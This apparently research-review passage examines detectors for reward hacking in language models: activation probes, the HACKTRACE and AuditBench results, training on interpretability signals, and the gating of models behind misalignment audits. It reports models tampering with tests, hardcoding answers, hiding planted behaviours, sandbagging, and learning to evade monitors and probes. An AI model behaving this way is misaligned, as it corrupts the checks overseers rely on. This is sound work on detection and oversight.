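Preventing the cheating also prevented the wider misbehaviour, as did more varied safety training. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable also removed the wider misbehaviour, although the model still learned to cheat. Rewarding much the same behaviour therefore produced very different policies depending on how the instructions described it, and an overseer who inspected only the reward wouldn't have predicted the difference.

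MacDiarmid and colleagues told the model how to cheat, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model would develop the same misbehaviour without that help. They also found the misbehaviour with behavioural tests. For internal inspection, the main lesson is that catching reward hacking early could prevent worse problems than bad code.

### From activations to an alarm

Most policy-side detectors are probes trained to tell reward hacking from honest work. A probe can score the activations at every token, and a full program has hundreds of tokens, so researchers also need a rule for combining these scores into one. They then choose a threshold above which the detector flags the program.

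A lower threshold catches more hacks but flags more honest work. Recall is the share of hacks that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of honest outputs it flags. Researchers often summarise performance across all thresholds with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen hack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest output. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Even an excellent detector can raise many false alarms if hacks are rare. If one in 100 of A2's programs is a hack, a detector that catches every hack and flags 1% of honest programs will raise about as many false alarms as correct ones.

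In 2023, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues made an early attempt to inspect trained policies. Without using a detector, they compared small language models before and after reinforcement learning, hoping to find what the training had rewarded. They trained two sparse autoencoders of different sizes on each model's activations, kept the features that appeared in both, and had GPT-4 describe them. In one experiment, they rewarded a model with 70 million parameters for continuing film reviews in a positive tone. GPT-4's descriptions mentioned opinions or reviews of films for 21 of 50 features from the trained model, compared with 13 from the original model.

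That is a small difference, and the 13 features are suspicious, because a general-purpose language model is unlikely to devote a quarter of its features to opinions about films. All the texts were film reviews, as Marks and colleagues pointed out, so GPT-4 could have described a feature for negative opinions in general as one for negative opinions about films. They concluded that the data didn't give a clear picture of the reward the model had learned.

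### Telling two versions of a model apart

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, built a detector for Falcon, Llama and Qwen language models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters each. They trained a control version of each model on ordinary instructions and answers, and a hacking version on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of answers that exploit weak ways of grading mostly harmless tasks.

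They trained sparse autoencoders on activations from the last four layers of both versions. For each layer, they then trained a linear classifier to tell from the features at a single token which version had written it. The detector averages the classifiers' probabilities over tokens and layers:

$$P(\text{hack}) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}} \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} p_{t,\ell}.$$

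Here $p_{t,\ell}$ is the probability at token $t$ and layer $\ell$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of layers, and $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of tokens in the written reasoning, or in the answer if there is no written reasoning. The detector raises an alarm if the average is at least 0.5.

Wilhelm and colleagues tested it on new versions trained on mixtures of the two datasets. Its average probability rose with the share of hacking examples, although the rise levelled off in Qwen. They also had GPT-4o judge whether each answer was a hack and compared the alarms with its judgements. The table shows the F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and has a maximum of 1.

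| Share of hacking examples in training | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (control) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

F1 doesn't count honest answers that the detector correctly leaves unflagged, so these scores don't give a false-alarm rate, and Wilhelm and colleagues don't report one. F1 also depends on how common hacks are. If GPT-4o had judged 82% of the answers to be hacks, a detector that flagged every answer would have scored 0.90. The perfect scores for the control versions are also hard to interpret, because the F1 score for hacks is undefined when there are no hacks and the detector flags nothing.

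A more basic problem is that the classifiers may have learned to recognise differences in writing rather than hacking. The study labelled every token from the hacking version as hacking, even in an honest answer. The two versions had also learned from different datasets, so they probably differed in style and length as well as honesty. Both versions answered the same test requests, which rules out differences in the questions but not in the writing. The rising probability for mixed versions doesn't rule this out, because those versions learned from the same two datasets. A text classifier trained on the answers would have shown whether the activations added anything beyond the text, but the study didn't include one.

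Wilhelm and colleagues present early warning as a central advantage of reading activations. During written reasoning, the hacking probability was highest near the start in Llama and near the end in Qwen. Asking for written reasoning also raised the average probability in some lightly contaminated versions, mainly Llama and Falcon, but not in the control versions. But the F1 scores in the table are for direct answers, where the detector averages over the complete answer, so they don't show how well it would work partway through.

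### Learning from observed shortcuts

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) labelled individual attempts instead of versions of a model. A single model, Qwen3-8B, tried to solve programming-contest problems. It had up to three rounds to write a program, see the results of some tests and revise its work. In one setting it could also edit the tests, and in the other they were read-only.

GPT-5.4 examined the final files and marked attempts as shortcuts if they weakened the tests, printed memorised answers, treated the visible test cases specially or otherwise got around the tests. A rule labelled another 36,661 attempts as honest because they had failed the visible tests and left them unchanged. GPT-5.4 checked 901 such attempts and found five shortcuts. The dataset has 173,561 attempts. The test portion has 40,552 attempts on problems that the detectors hadn't seen, and about a fifth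 of these attempts are shortcuts. A person audited 305 test attempts with help from a language model and agreed with 97.0% of the labels.

The labels count a shortcut as cheating even if it fails. If A2 deletes one failing test but another still fails, a developer would want to know about the attempt. Jiang and colleagues instead trained detectors to recognise only successful cheating, with failed shortcuts included as examples of acceptable behaviour. In the setting with editable tests, six of the seven detectors did worse than chance at recognising attempts to cheat.

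The main activation detector joins the activations from layers 18 and 24 at each token $i$ and computes a score:

$$u_i = w^{\top}\,\mathrm{LN}\big([h_{18}[i];\, h_{24}[i]]\big) + b.$$

LN rescales the joined vector, and the detector learns $w$ and $b$ from the labels. The detector then averages the eight highest token scores. A shortcut, such as a line that removes a test, may take up only a few tokens, so an ordinary average could hide it. If eight tokens score 5 and the other 592 score 0, the ordinary average is 0.07 and the average of the top eight is 5.

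Jiang and colleagues compared this detector with several others. One used 22 simple features of the finished files, such as whether test cases had disappeared and how many expected outputs appeared in the program. Another counted words and short phrases. The researchers also asked Qwen3-8B directly whether each submission took a shortcut. For a self-report probe, they gave the model the finished files, the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and the answer "Yes", then read the activations. Their combined detector added the code-feature score to scores from several activation detectors.

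A detector could score well just by recognising problems that invite cheating, so they calculated the AUC separately for each problem and averaged the results. The table also shows recall with a single threshold for all problems, set to give a 1% false-alarm rate.

| Detector | AUC, all | AUC, editable tests | AUC, read-only tests | Recall at 1% false alarms | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
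| Words and phrases | 0.953 | 0.946 | 0.967 | 83.4% | 0.8 ms |
| Code features | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.973 | 74.6% | 1.2 ms |
| Asking Qwen3-8B | 0.785 | 0.672 | 0.995 | 68.4% | 35.7 ms |
| Self-report probe | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.998 | 90.9% | 30.8 ms |
| Activations, top eight tokens | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.997 | 92.0% | 3.2 ms |
| Activations and code features | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.999 | 99.3% | 8.4 ms |

By AUC, the code features did almost as well as the activations. They did better when the tests were editable, where they caught 93.4% of shortcuts at a 1% false-alarm rate and the activation detector caught 70.9%. The strongest evidence for using activations is that the combined detector caught nearly all the shortcuts at a threshold where the code features alone missed a quarter. The combined detector's AUC is only 0.004 higher than the self-report probe's, and Jiang and colleagues estimate that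 mistakes in the unjudged labels could produce a difference that small. The code features may also have had an advantage, because GPT-5.4 had some of the same information about changes to the tests when it labeled the data.

The activation detector can also run before the model finishes writing. Its AUC was 0.917 halfway through the last round and 0.949 three quarters of the way through. The shortcut could already have been in the first half, so these results don't show that the detector gave a warning before it.

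### New prompts, models and shortcuts

The main prompts invited cheating by instructing Qwen to make the tests pass by any means necessary, and the read-only version also stated that printing the expected answers was acceptable. A model with permission to cheat has no incentive to hide it, and 93% of the shortcuts in the read-only test data had a comment identifying them. A detector could find these easily and still miss a policy that concealed its cheating.

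Jiang and colleagues therefore collected more attempts with neutral prompts and ran the same detectors without retraining. With read-only tests, shortcuts fell from 22% of attempts to 0.9%, or 37 out of 4,000. At the threshold that had given 1% false alarms on the main data, the activation detector caught 73% of the 37 shortcuts and flagged about 0.1% of honest attempts, or roughly 27 correct alarms and four false ones. This is encouraging, but 37 examples from ten problems are too few for a precise estimate.

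When the tests were editable, removing the invitation made little difference. Shortcuts made up 19.5% of attempts, up from 16.3% with the invitation, so being able to edit the tests seems to have mattered more than permission to cheat. The activation detector caught 82% of the shortcuts but flagged 3.0% of honest attempts, three times the intended rate. Jiang and colleagues didn't report results for the code features or the combined detector with either neutral prompt.

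They also repeated the experiment with editable tests on Llama 3.1, a model of similar size, and trained new detectors on its activations. This tests whether the method works on another model, but not whether a trained detector transfers between models. The activation detector had an AUC of 0.920, the combined detector 0.987 and the code features alone 0.995, so adding activations to the code features made the result slightly worse. Nearly all of Llama's shortcuts involved editing the tests, which the code features measure directly. Checking whether the test file had changed gave an AUC of 0.942 on its own.

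A developer can't count on a detector to recognise a shortcut unlike those it was trained on. Jiang and colleagues trained some detectors only on attempts with editable tests, where nearly all the cheating was test tampering, then tried them on attempts with read-only tests, where the model cheated inside the program. The detector that averages the top eight tokens had an AUC of 0.959, but one that learned how much weight to give each token had 0.671, and one that used only the last token had 0.592. When the training data included both kinds of cheating, all of them reached at least 0.995.

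A2's unsafe query is even further from the training examples. A2 learned to write it because people rated such programs highly, and it may never have processed the query as a way around the rules. Neither study tested its detector on faults that people had mistakenly rewarded.

### Good reasoning or a finished answer

A detector can be accurate without measuring what its name suggests. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, found a clear example in written reasoning. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on Llama's activations for 2,000 pieces of reasoning from a public collection, half with high rewards and half with low rewards.

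They then selected the features that best separated the two groups. On a map of these features, the groups formed clean clusters, with a silhouette score of 0.79. This score compares how close each point is to its own group and to the other group, so 1 means complete separation and 0 means none. With all the features, the score was 0.005. Someone who saw only the map might have thought the autoencoder had found features for good reasoning.

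But the two groups also differed in simpler ways. Of the high-reward texts, 99% had a final answer in a box, compared with 69% of the low-reward texts. All the high-reward texts had a properly closed reasoning section, compared with 83% of the low-reward texts. The high-reward texts were also longer, with a median of 1,211 words against 453. These three properties alone gave an AUC of 0.70. A classifier that counted words and phrases reached 0.83 in cross-validation and 0.75 on separate texts. Nagilla and colleagues concluded that the features mostly reflected whether the solution was complete. A general-purpose autoencoder, trained on ordinary text, yielded no features that separated the groups.

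Their controls are good reason not to treat the clusters as evidence of reasoning quality, especially because they selected the features and measured the separation on the same texts. The evidence that completeness is the main explanation is weaker. The AUC of 0.70 had a reported spread of ±0.20. The text classifier still scored 0.83 after they removed numbers and words about the answer's format, so other differences in wording must have helped it. They also didn't test whether the selected features responded when only completeness changed.

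Nagilla and colleagues didn't study either of the reward-hacking detectors, but similar checks apply to both. Wilhelm and colleagues' results are more open to doubt, because they didn't compare their detector with baselines that use text or length. Jiang and colleagues did, and found that length matters in their data too. When the tests were editable, responses that took shortcuts tended to be short, and treating shorter final responses as more suspicious would detect them with an AUC of 0.78. Many of these attempts gutted the test file and included no program.

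Whether an attempt passed the visible tests could also help classify it, so they repeated the comparison using only attempts that passed. With read-only tests, the activation detector still had an AUC of 0.993, but seven simple features of the program reached 0.983. With editable tests, the activation detector fell to 0.906, below the 0.969 for the program features, although only 17 problems had enough data for this comparison.

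The detectors may also be responding to comments that name the shortcut. Jiang and colleagues tested this on 2,132 programs that were written by further-trained versions of Qwen and contained no words such as "hardcode", "expected" or "placeholder". One of their activation detectors still had an AUC of 0.980, so it wasn't relying only on those words. But the shortcuts were still in the code, and a careful reviewer might have found them without seeing any activations.

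## Whether internal checks should feed the training signal

A developer with a probe that reliably flags A2's shortcuts could subtract the probe's output from A2's reward, so that training discourages shortcuts as they appear. Or the developer could use the probe only to audit finished versions of A2. It may not be possible to do both, because training on the probe could make it useless for the audit.

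Some made-up scores show why. A2 gets 5 points for an honest program and 8 for a shortcut. If A2 loses 4 points whenever the probe detects a shortcut, a detected shortcut scores 4, less than an honest program. But a shortcut that the probe misses still scores 8, the highest of the three. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that models trained against monitors have sometimes learned to evade them.

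Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, wants to use them in training. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes current training as expensive guesswork, in which developers train a model, evaluate it, adjust the set-up and try again. The company would rather look at what a model is learning from each example and correct that during training. Critics call this "the most forbidden technique". They argue in *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, an online discussion of the company's plan, that optimising against an interpretability tool eventually degrades the tool. They want to reserve such tools for evaluation, much like a test set, which is data that developers keep out of training so that they can get an unbiased measurement later.

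In *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda defends research on using internals in training. All training optimises an imperfect stand-in for what people want, and he sees no fundamental reason to allow this for behaviour but forbid it for internals. Some aims may also be easier to specify internally, such as doing the right thing for the right reason and not because the model detects that someone is watching. He also doubts that interpretability is good enough yet to serve as a test set, since he doesn't trust any existing lie detector.

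### Hubinger's designs

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) develops versions of both options for reward modelling. It compares designs by argument and reports no experiments.

In one single-level design, people train a reward model and an agent together, and the agent learns to halt in situations unlike those in its training. People also examine the internals of both and give feedback on what they find. This feedback can go directly into training. If the agent still turns out badly, people can throw it away and start again.

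Hubinger doubts that people could reliably spot deception in a model that was trying to hide it, so he suggests checking for simpler properties that would rule it out. People could verify that the reward model only judges and doesn't search for ways to achieve a goal of its own. They could also verify that the agent is myopic, meaning that it chooses each output by a fixed standard and ignores later consequences. A myopic A2 wouldn't write an honest program to earn trust that it could exploit later. But many useful rewards depend on a whole sequence of actions. For those, people would have to verify that the agent ignores everything beyond the current task, which Hubinger expects to be harder.

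In that design people inspect the networks without help. His design for recursive reward modelling gives them an assistant. Hubinger writes $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$ for a person who can consult the model $M$. In the code example, a person with A1 judges A2's programs, and the same pair also examines A2 and estimates how likely it is to behave deceptively or catastrophically. Training then raises A2's score and lowers this estimate at the same time. Hubinger gives no formula, but A2's objective could be written as

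$$\text{average score from reward model 2} \;-\; \lambda \times \text{estimated probability of catastrophe},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the estimate counts. Reward model 2 gets a similar penalty. This design also requires more of A1, which would have to help interpret activations as well as review code.

The alternative is intermittent oversight, in which the person and the assistant inspect the model at intervals and their findings don't affect its reward. An inspection might come too late, after A2 has become deceptive and started to hide it, so Hubinger wants inspections often enough to catch deception as soon as it appears. A constant penalty could prevent deception from developing, but training against the check could also produce a model that passes it without having the property it tests for.

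A constant penalty takes much more of the overseers' time than intermittent oversight, but it makes a training run more likely to end in a model that passes inspection. With intermittent oversight, developers might never get one if ordinary training doesn't produce networks that people can understand.

Hubinger first describes both options for models that learn by imitating an assisted person. There, the overseer is at least as capable as whatever the model imitates, although the model might still surpass it. Recursive reward modelling offers less assurance, because A2 learns from scores and may find programs that neither the person nor A1 would have thought of. Hubinger also worries that reward modelling may produce deception more readily than imitation does, which would make oversight harder. He explains the incentive to deceive in a related design, where a model learns directly from an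 overseer's approval. Such a model gains by fooling the overseer, and by obscuring its internals if the overseer inspects them. But he suggests that reward modelling might also help oversight by training assistants that are better at using interpretability tools.

### Turning a probe's output into a reward

The strongest evidence for using internals in training comes from *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026). The researchers work at Goodfire, so they have a stake in the answer. They set out to reduce hallucinations (false claims presented as fact) in Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google language model with 12 billion parameters.

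Prasad and colleagues used about 20,000 questions that call for long answers on subjects such as biology, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, another Google model, picked out the checkable claims in Gemma's answers and searched the web to see whether they were supported. The researchers then trained probes on Gemma's activations to reproduce these judgements with much less computation. One probe locates claims and another estimates the probability that a claim is false. If the probability is high, the system prompts the policy, in a separate exchange, to keep, retract or correct the claim.

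Two further probes provide the reward, one for retractions and one for corrections. Each estimates the probability that the reply has dealt with the error. The full reward is

$$R = \text{legibility} \times \text{relevance} \times p(h_{\text{base}}),$$

where $p$ is the probe's estimate and $h_{\text{base}}$ stands for the activations that the original Gemma computes when it reads the reply. The original Gemma also rates legibility and relevance, but in words. Because the terms are multiplied, an irrelevant reply earns little even if the probe's estimate is high.

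The activations come from a frozen copy of Gemma, and training changes only the policy, so the policy can raise its reward only by writing something different, not by changing its own activations. This makes the probe much like an ordinary reward model. A commenter on Nanda's essay points out that a reward model whose last step is a weighted sum is basically a probe on the final activation. Prasad and colleagues argue that their probes have fewer ways to learn a wrong rule because they are simple and use features that Gemma already has.

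After 360 training steps, the complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. For each flagged claim, the system drew 32 replies from the policy and used the probes to choose one. Of the 58 percentage points, 10 came from the policy making fewer false claims in the first place, and 13 came from corrections and retractions that resolved an error. The other 35 came from inserting the replies into the answer while the policy was still writing it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate.

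Training was responsible for only part of the reduction in hallucinations. Without inserted replies, the trained system reduced hallucinations by 31%. The untrained Gemma achieved about the same reduction when it used the same probes to find errors and inserted its own replies. Much of the benefit therefore came from using the probes while the model was answering, which doesn't require training on them. The system also left many errors in place, since it caught only 56% of the trained policy's hallucinations and mishandled 42% of those.

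Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, and the researchers estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000. The policy's answers contained 63.4 checkable claims on average, compared with 63.6 before training, so it hadn't improved just by saying less. Most benchmark scores barely changed, though the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2.

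### Whether the probe still worked

Prasad and colleagues then checked whether training had made the reward probes unreliable. They ran the probes on the trained policy's activations instead of the frozen copy's, and again used them to choose among 32 replies. The system corrected and retracted almost the same share of false claims either way. The probe that detects false claims also worked on the trained policy. When the system didn't insert replies into the answer, 88% of the claims this probe flagged were false, and it flagged 61% of all the false claims.

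This is good evidence that a developer can train on a frozen probe and still use it afterwards, though the comparison of the reward probes used only one training run. It is much weaker evidence about training on a policy's own activations, because the policy's reward didn't depend on its activations, so changing them couldn't raise its reward. Prasad and colleagues add that more training might eventually defeat the safeguard. The same Gemini procedure supplied the training labels and the final evaluation, so its mistakes could have gone unnoticed, although the researchers checked many of its judgements by hand.

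A developer could apply the method to A2 by having a frozen early version of it read each new program and rewarding A2 when a probe finds no security hole. But Prasad and colleagues used web searches to get ground truth from outside the models. In the code example, the labels come from people who trust A1, so the probe would learn to classify unsafe queries as safe.

Nanda is more worried about methods that retrain the probe during training, for example every 100 steps. Training would then push the policy to evade each new probe, and might produce activations that no probe can read. He guesses that a developer who trains against a single frozen probe can fit a new one to the finished model, but he lists this as an open question.

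How the probe's output reaches the policy may also matter. If a developer computes the gradient through the probe, training can directly change the activations to lower the probe's output. If the output serves only as a reward, the policy has to learn by trial and error. Nanda finds the reward-only method less concerning. A commenter disagrees, guessing that a policy trained by trial and error would learn to avoid many probes at once, whereas one trained on the gradient would probably defeat only that probe. Neither cites an experiment that compares the two methods.

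Goodfire agrees that crude methods fail. In its example, a model is trained on arithmetic solutions written in the style of a pirate. If developers delete the "pirate" direction from each update to the network, the model still learns the style in another way. The company reports that training hasn't yet bypassed some of its other methods, which are designed to avoid working against what the model learns from the data. A critic in the online discussion replies that selecting what a model learns is safe only if people can interpret every part of the update, because otherwise the pressure moves to the parts they don't understand.

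Goodfire suggests training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another, to keep an independent check. How much this helps depends on how much the tools' errors overlap. If two detectors each miss 10% of shortcuts, only 1% get past both when their misses are unrelated, but 10% do when they miss the same ones. Two probes trained on the same labels could easily miss the same shortcuts.

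### When the signal conflicts with the task

Whether training spoils a monitor may depend on what else the policy earns rewards for. In *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought*, Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026) developed this idea for the reasoning a model writes before it answers. They divide the reward into one part that depends only on the final output and another that depends only on the reasoning. They then ask whether reasoning that earns a high reward can also accurately describe the computation that the output reward requires.

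Suppose A2 gets its output reward for passing tests. Kaufmann and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- **In conflict.** Only a shortcut will pass the tests, and A2 loses points for mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning. No accurate description of what it does can earn both rewards.
- **Orthogonal.** A2 earns points for reasoning in capital letters. It can do this and still describe its work accurately, whether or not it cheats.
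- **Aligned.** A2 earns points for sound reasoning steps, and following them leads it to a better program.

They predict that only the conflicting rewards will make the reasoning less informative. To test this, they trained models with several pairs of rewards on each of two tasks, inserting a backdoor into code and tracking a series of coin flips. Monitors that read the reasoning became much less effective under conflicting rewards but remained effective under the others. In the coin task, even a penalty for length caused a conflict, because the model began to use abbreviations that a reader couldn't interpret reliably. Conflicting rewards were also harder to optimise, which may explain why some earlier experiments found no damage.

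The framework assumes that the model starts out reasoning openly and that the important computation happens in the text. It applies only partly to activations. A model's text can differ from its computation, but activations are part of the computation, so changing them to satisfy a probe may also change what the model does. That would be a reason to train on internals. But a probe detects a computation only in the form it learned from its training examples, and the policy might learn to do the same thing in another form. Kaufmann and colleagues didn't test probes.

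Their question is still useful to ask before training on a probe. In the hallucination study, the rewards probably didn't conflict, since an accurate correction can easily be legible and relevant too. A2's situation is harder if its tests are weak and a shortcut is the easiest way to pass them. The success of *Features as Rewards* is therefore weak evidence about whether a probe would keep working there. Making the tests harder to cheat would reduce the conflict, and could protect the probe more than any change to the probe itself.

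Some evidence suggests that training on text can affect what probes find. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), researchers trained models to write reasoning that carries more information about their outputs. Activation probes and text monitors then both became better at predicting safety-related behaviour on three benchmarks. This doesn't show that damage would spread from text to activations in the same way.

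Keeping a monitor out of training doesn't fully protect it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that training on outputs alone can make written reasoning less revealing, partly because a model that learns to give safe-looking answers may also produce safe-looking reasoning. It also proposes two ways to reduce the problem. If output training affects activations similarly, an internal audit could become less accurate even if it was never used in training.

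### Rejecting models until one passes

A developer who keeps the audit out of the training signal still has to decide what to do when a model fails it. Discarding the model, changing something and training another also selects for models that pass.

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, compares using an audit only to accept or reject trained models with training on the audit. Suppose that 10% of training runs produce an aligned model, one that pursues what its developers intend, and that the audit passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of 100 runs, 9 of the 10 aligned models pass, and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones. A developer who keeps training new models until one passes therefore has a 50% chance of ending up with an aligned one.

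If the developer penalises failure during training, and a small change to the weights can make a failing model pass, then nearly every model passes and the chance that a passing model is aligned stays at about 10%. The essay concludes that training on a misalignment detector is doomed but that using one to reject models is a good idea.

Rejection is gentler because the audit gives one pass or fail for an entire run, whereas gradient training can use the check to adjust all the weights thousands of times. But rejection still selects for models that pass the audit. Suppose none of the developer's methods can produce an aligned model, and each attempt has a 10% chance of passing by mistake. The chance that at least one of ten attempts passes is then $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. Developers also don't choose their next attempt at random. They keep the changes that seemed to help, and the essay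 concedes that this kind of search can overfit the test.

The 50% figure also depends on the runs being independent. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the essay, points out that successive runs share data, methods and often the same researchers, so each failure is evidence that the whole approach is poor. For example, suppose a developer's approach either produces aligned models 20% of the time or never does, and both possibilities are equally likely. A model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. If nine models fail and the tenth passes, the tenth has only about a 21% chance of being aligned.

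The reply also argues that training on the check can sometimes be the better choice. In terms of odds,

$$\frac{P(\text{aligned} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{misaligned} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{aligned})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{misaligned})} \times \frac{P(\text{aligned})}{P(\text{misaligned})}.$$

Training on the check usually makes the first ratio on the right worse, but it may improve the second. If it raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60% but made the audit worthless, the developer would have a 60% chance of getting an aligned model, compared with 50% from rejection. The reply's author thinks this is most plausible early in training, when a model may be too weak to fool the check and its values may still be easy to change. Nobody has measured these quantities for recursive reward modelling. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment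 probably has to be behavioral* adds that more robust detectors would be more useful for either purpose.

Cost also limits how many models a developer can reject. In the essay's example, only 18% of models pass, so a developer would need between five and six complete runs on average. The reply suggests auditing cheaper trial runs instead, to learn which training methods tend to produce aligned models before starting an expensive run. Either way, it would help to record how many versions of A2 failed before one passed, because a pass is weaker evidence of alignment when it follows many failures.

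## Whether inspection finds what behavioural evaluation misses

Rejecting faulty versions of A2 helps only if an audit can find their faults. Internal tools are worth including in that audit if they find faults that the developer would still miss after spending the same effort on more behavioural tests.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

Researchers can measure whether inspection finds what behavioural evaluation misses by giving the same auditor the same budget each time and changing only the tools. The budget should cover the tools' computing as well as the auditor's, because a tool that sends A2 a hundred requests in one call gives the auditor far more evidence than a tool that sends one.

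The auditor must not know what the fault is, because someone who already suspects that A2 edits its tests can just look at the test files. The auditor should also examine some sound models, so that researchers can count false alarms. Otherwise an auditor who reports a fault in every model will appear to do very well.

Each finding also needs a causal test. If a feature makes A2 edit its tests, suppressing that feature should stop the editing and leave A2's other work unchanged. Simple measures of the finished code have detected reward hacking as well as some activation-based detectors, so a high success rate doesn't prove that an internal tool found anything that wasn't visible in the output.

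### Auditing models with planted faults

Researchers often plant the faults themselves so that they know the right answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two such studies from 2025. In one, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues hid a reward-hacking objective in a language model, and three of four human teams found it. In the other, Taylor and colleagues found that behavioural access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

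People can't repeat the hidden-objective challenge once they know the answer, so Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, gave it to an AI agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. They report that the agent succeeded. In one of their examples, the interpretability tools suggested that a model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent then checked and found that it did. Inspection supplied the hypothesis in that case, but because the agent had every tool at once, its success doesn't show how much each tool contributed.

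Sheshadri and colleagues tested the tools separately. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3, a language model with 70 billion parameters, each to have one of 14 unwanted behaviours, such as flattering users, hardcoding the test cases of impossible programming problems, or leaving loopholes in reward functions. They taught each behaviour to some models through example conversations and to others through invented documents that described the model as having it. They then trained the models not to confess. The milder method taught them to imitate evasive replies, and the more thorough one also penalised confessions.

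The auditor was an agent built on Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model under audit, and in most set-ups it had one more tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and a language model judged whether any of them matched the planted behaviour. Each model was audited 16 times with each set of tools, for a total of 896 audits per set.

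Three behavioural tools made the model write something other than an ordinary reply. In prefilling, the model continues a reply the auditor has started; in user sampling, it writes the user's message; and in text completion, it continues raw text outside any conversation. Each tool also had a version in which a helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts and returned all the results. Another tool, Petri, supplied the 50 most suspicious transcripts from automated conversations based on 106 standard scenarios.

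Three of the five internal tools interpreted the model's activations. One listed the strongest features from a sparse autoencoder. Another, the logit lens, decoded a middle layer's activations as if the network had stopped there. The third was an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe activations in words. The other two tools steered the model by adding a direction to its activations as it replied, one towards honesty and the other towards the kind of reply that prefilling produces.

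| Tools added to chat | Kind | Successful audits |
|---|---|---|
| None | Behavioural | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper model | Behavioural | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper model | Behavioural | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | Behavioural | 51.6% |
| The same three without a helper | Behavioural | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | Behavioural | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Internal | 22.3% |

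The internal tools helped only with the easiest models. With mild training against confession, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the behaviour came from documents, but made almost no difference when it came from example conversations. After the more thorough training, they lowered success by 3.5 percentage points for documents and 3.8 for conversations.

Averaged over all four groups, the five internal tools did about as well as chat alone. Honesty steering accounts for much of this poor result. Judging from the figures, the other four tools averaged roughly 3 points above chat. The activation oracle and prefill-based steering did best. The autoencoder and the logit lens gave little benefit in any group.

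The success of the best behavioural tools also depended on how the models had learned the behaviour. Text completion with a helper succeeded in 86.6% of audits when the behaviour came from documents and the training against confession was mild. These models had learned from raw text, so asking them to continue raw text suited them especially well. On the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had more thorough training against confession, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points. A2 would have learned its faults from rewards, which neither training on documents nor training on conversations imitates.

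### Useful evidence that didn't help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools' output by asking a language model to guess the behaviour from that output alone. They found that some tools that did well on this test did not help the agent, and they call this the tool-to-agent gap.

One example is close to A2. In the model that hardcoded test cases, the autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a good clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and it missed the hardcoding.

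Some tools also misled the agent. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating them. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model roughly a third as often as agents that only chatted with it. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, the agent never used it. A tool can therefore make an auditor less successful even when the auditor is free to ignore it.

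In one case, inspection clearly found something that chat had missed. A document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. Chat alone identified this in 1 of 16 audits. Adding the autoencoder raised this to 8, and the activation oracle raised it to 14. But two behavioural tools with helper models each reached 15. The model was one of 12 that the researchers had used to tune their tools, so these figures may overstate how well the tools work. No internal tool helped to find another behaviour, giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, but user sampling with a helper model found it in 15 of 16 audits of one model and 14 of 16 of another.

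### How far to trust the benchmark

*AuditBench* used the same auditor throughout and hid the fault from it, but the tools' budgets were unequal. The 25,000-token limit didn't count the tools' output or the helper model's work, so some behavioural tools could return a hundred extra replies per call. The autoencoder, logit lens and activation oracle analysed only a fixed set of 50 prompts, so the auditor couldn't use them on a suspicious reply, whereas a developer could examine A2's activations as it edits a test. These differences may explain part of the behavioural tools' lead.

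Another feature of the benchmark favours internal tools. The models acquired their behaviours in short, narrow training runs, which Sheshadri and colleagues say may leave clearer traces than faults that develop gradually. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* takes advantage of such traces. If $W_0$ is a matrix of weights before training and $W$ is the same matrix afterwards, one can approximate the change by its largest component:

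$$W - W_0 \approx \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top}.$$

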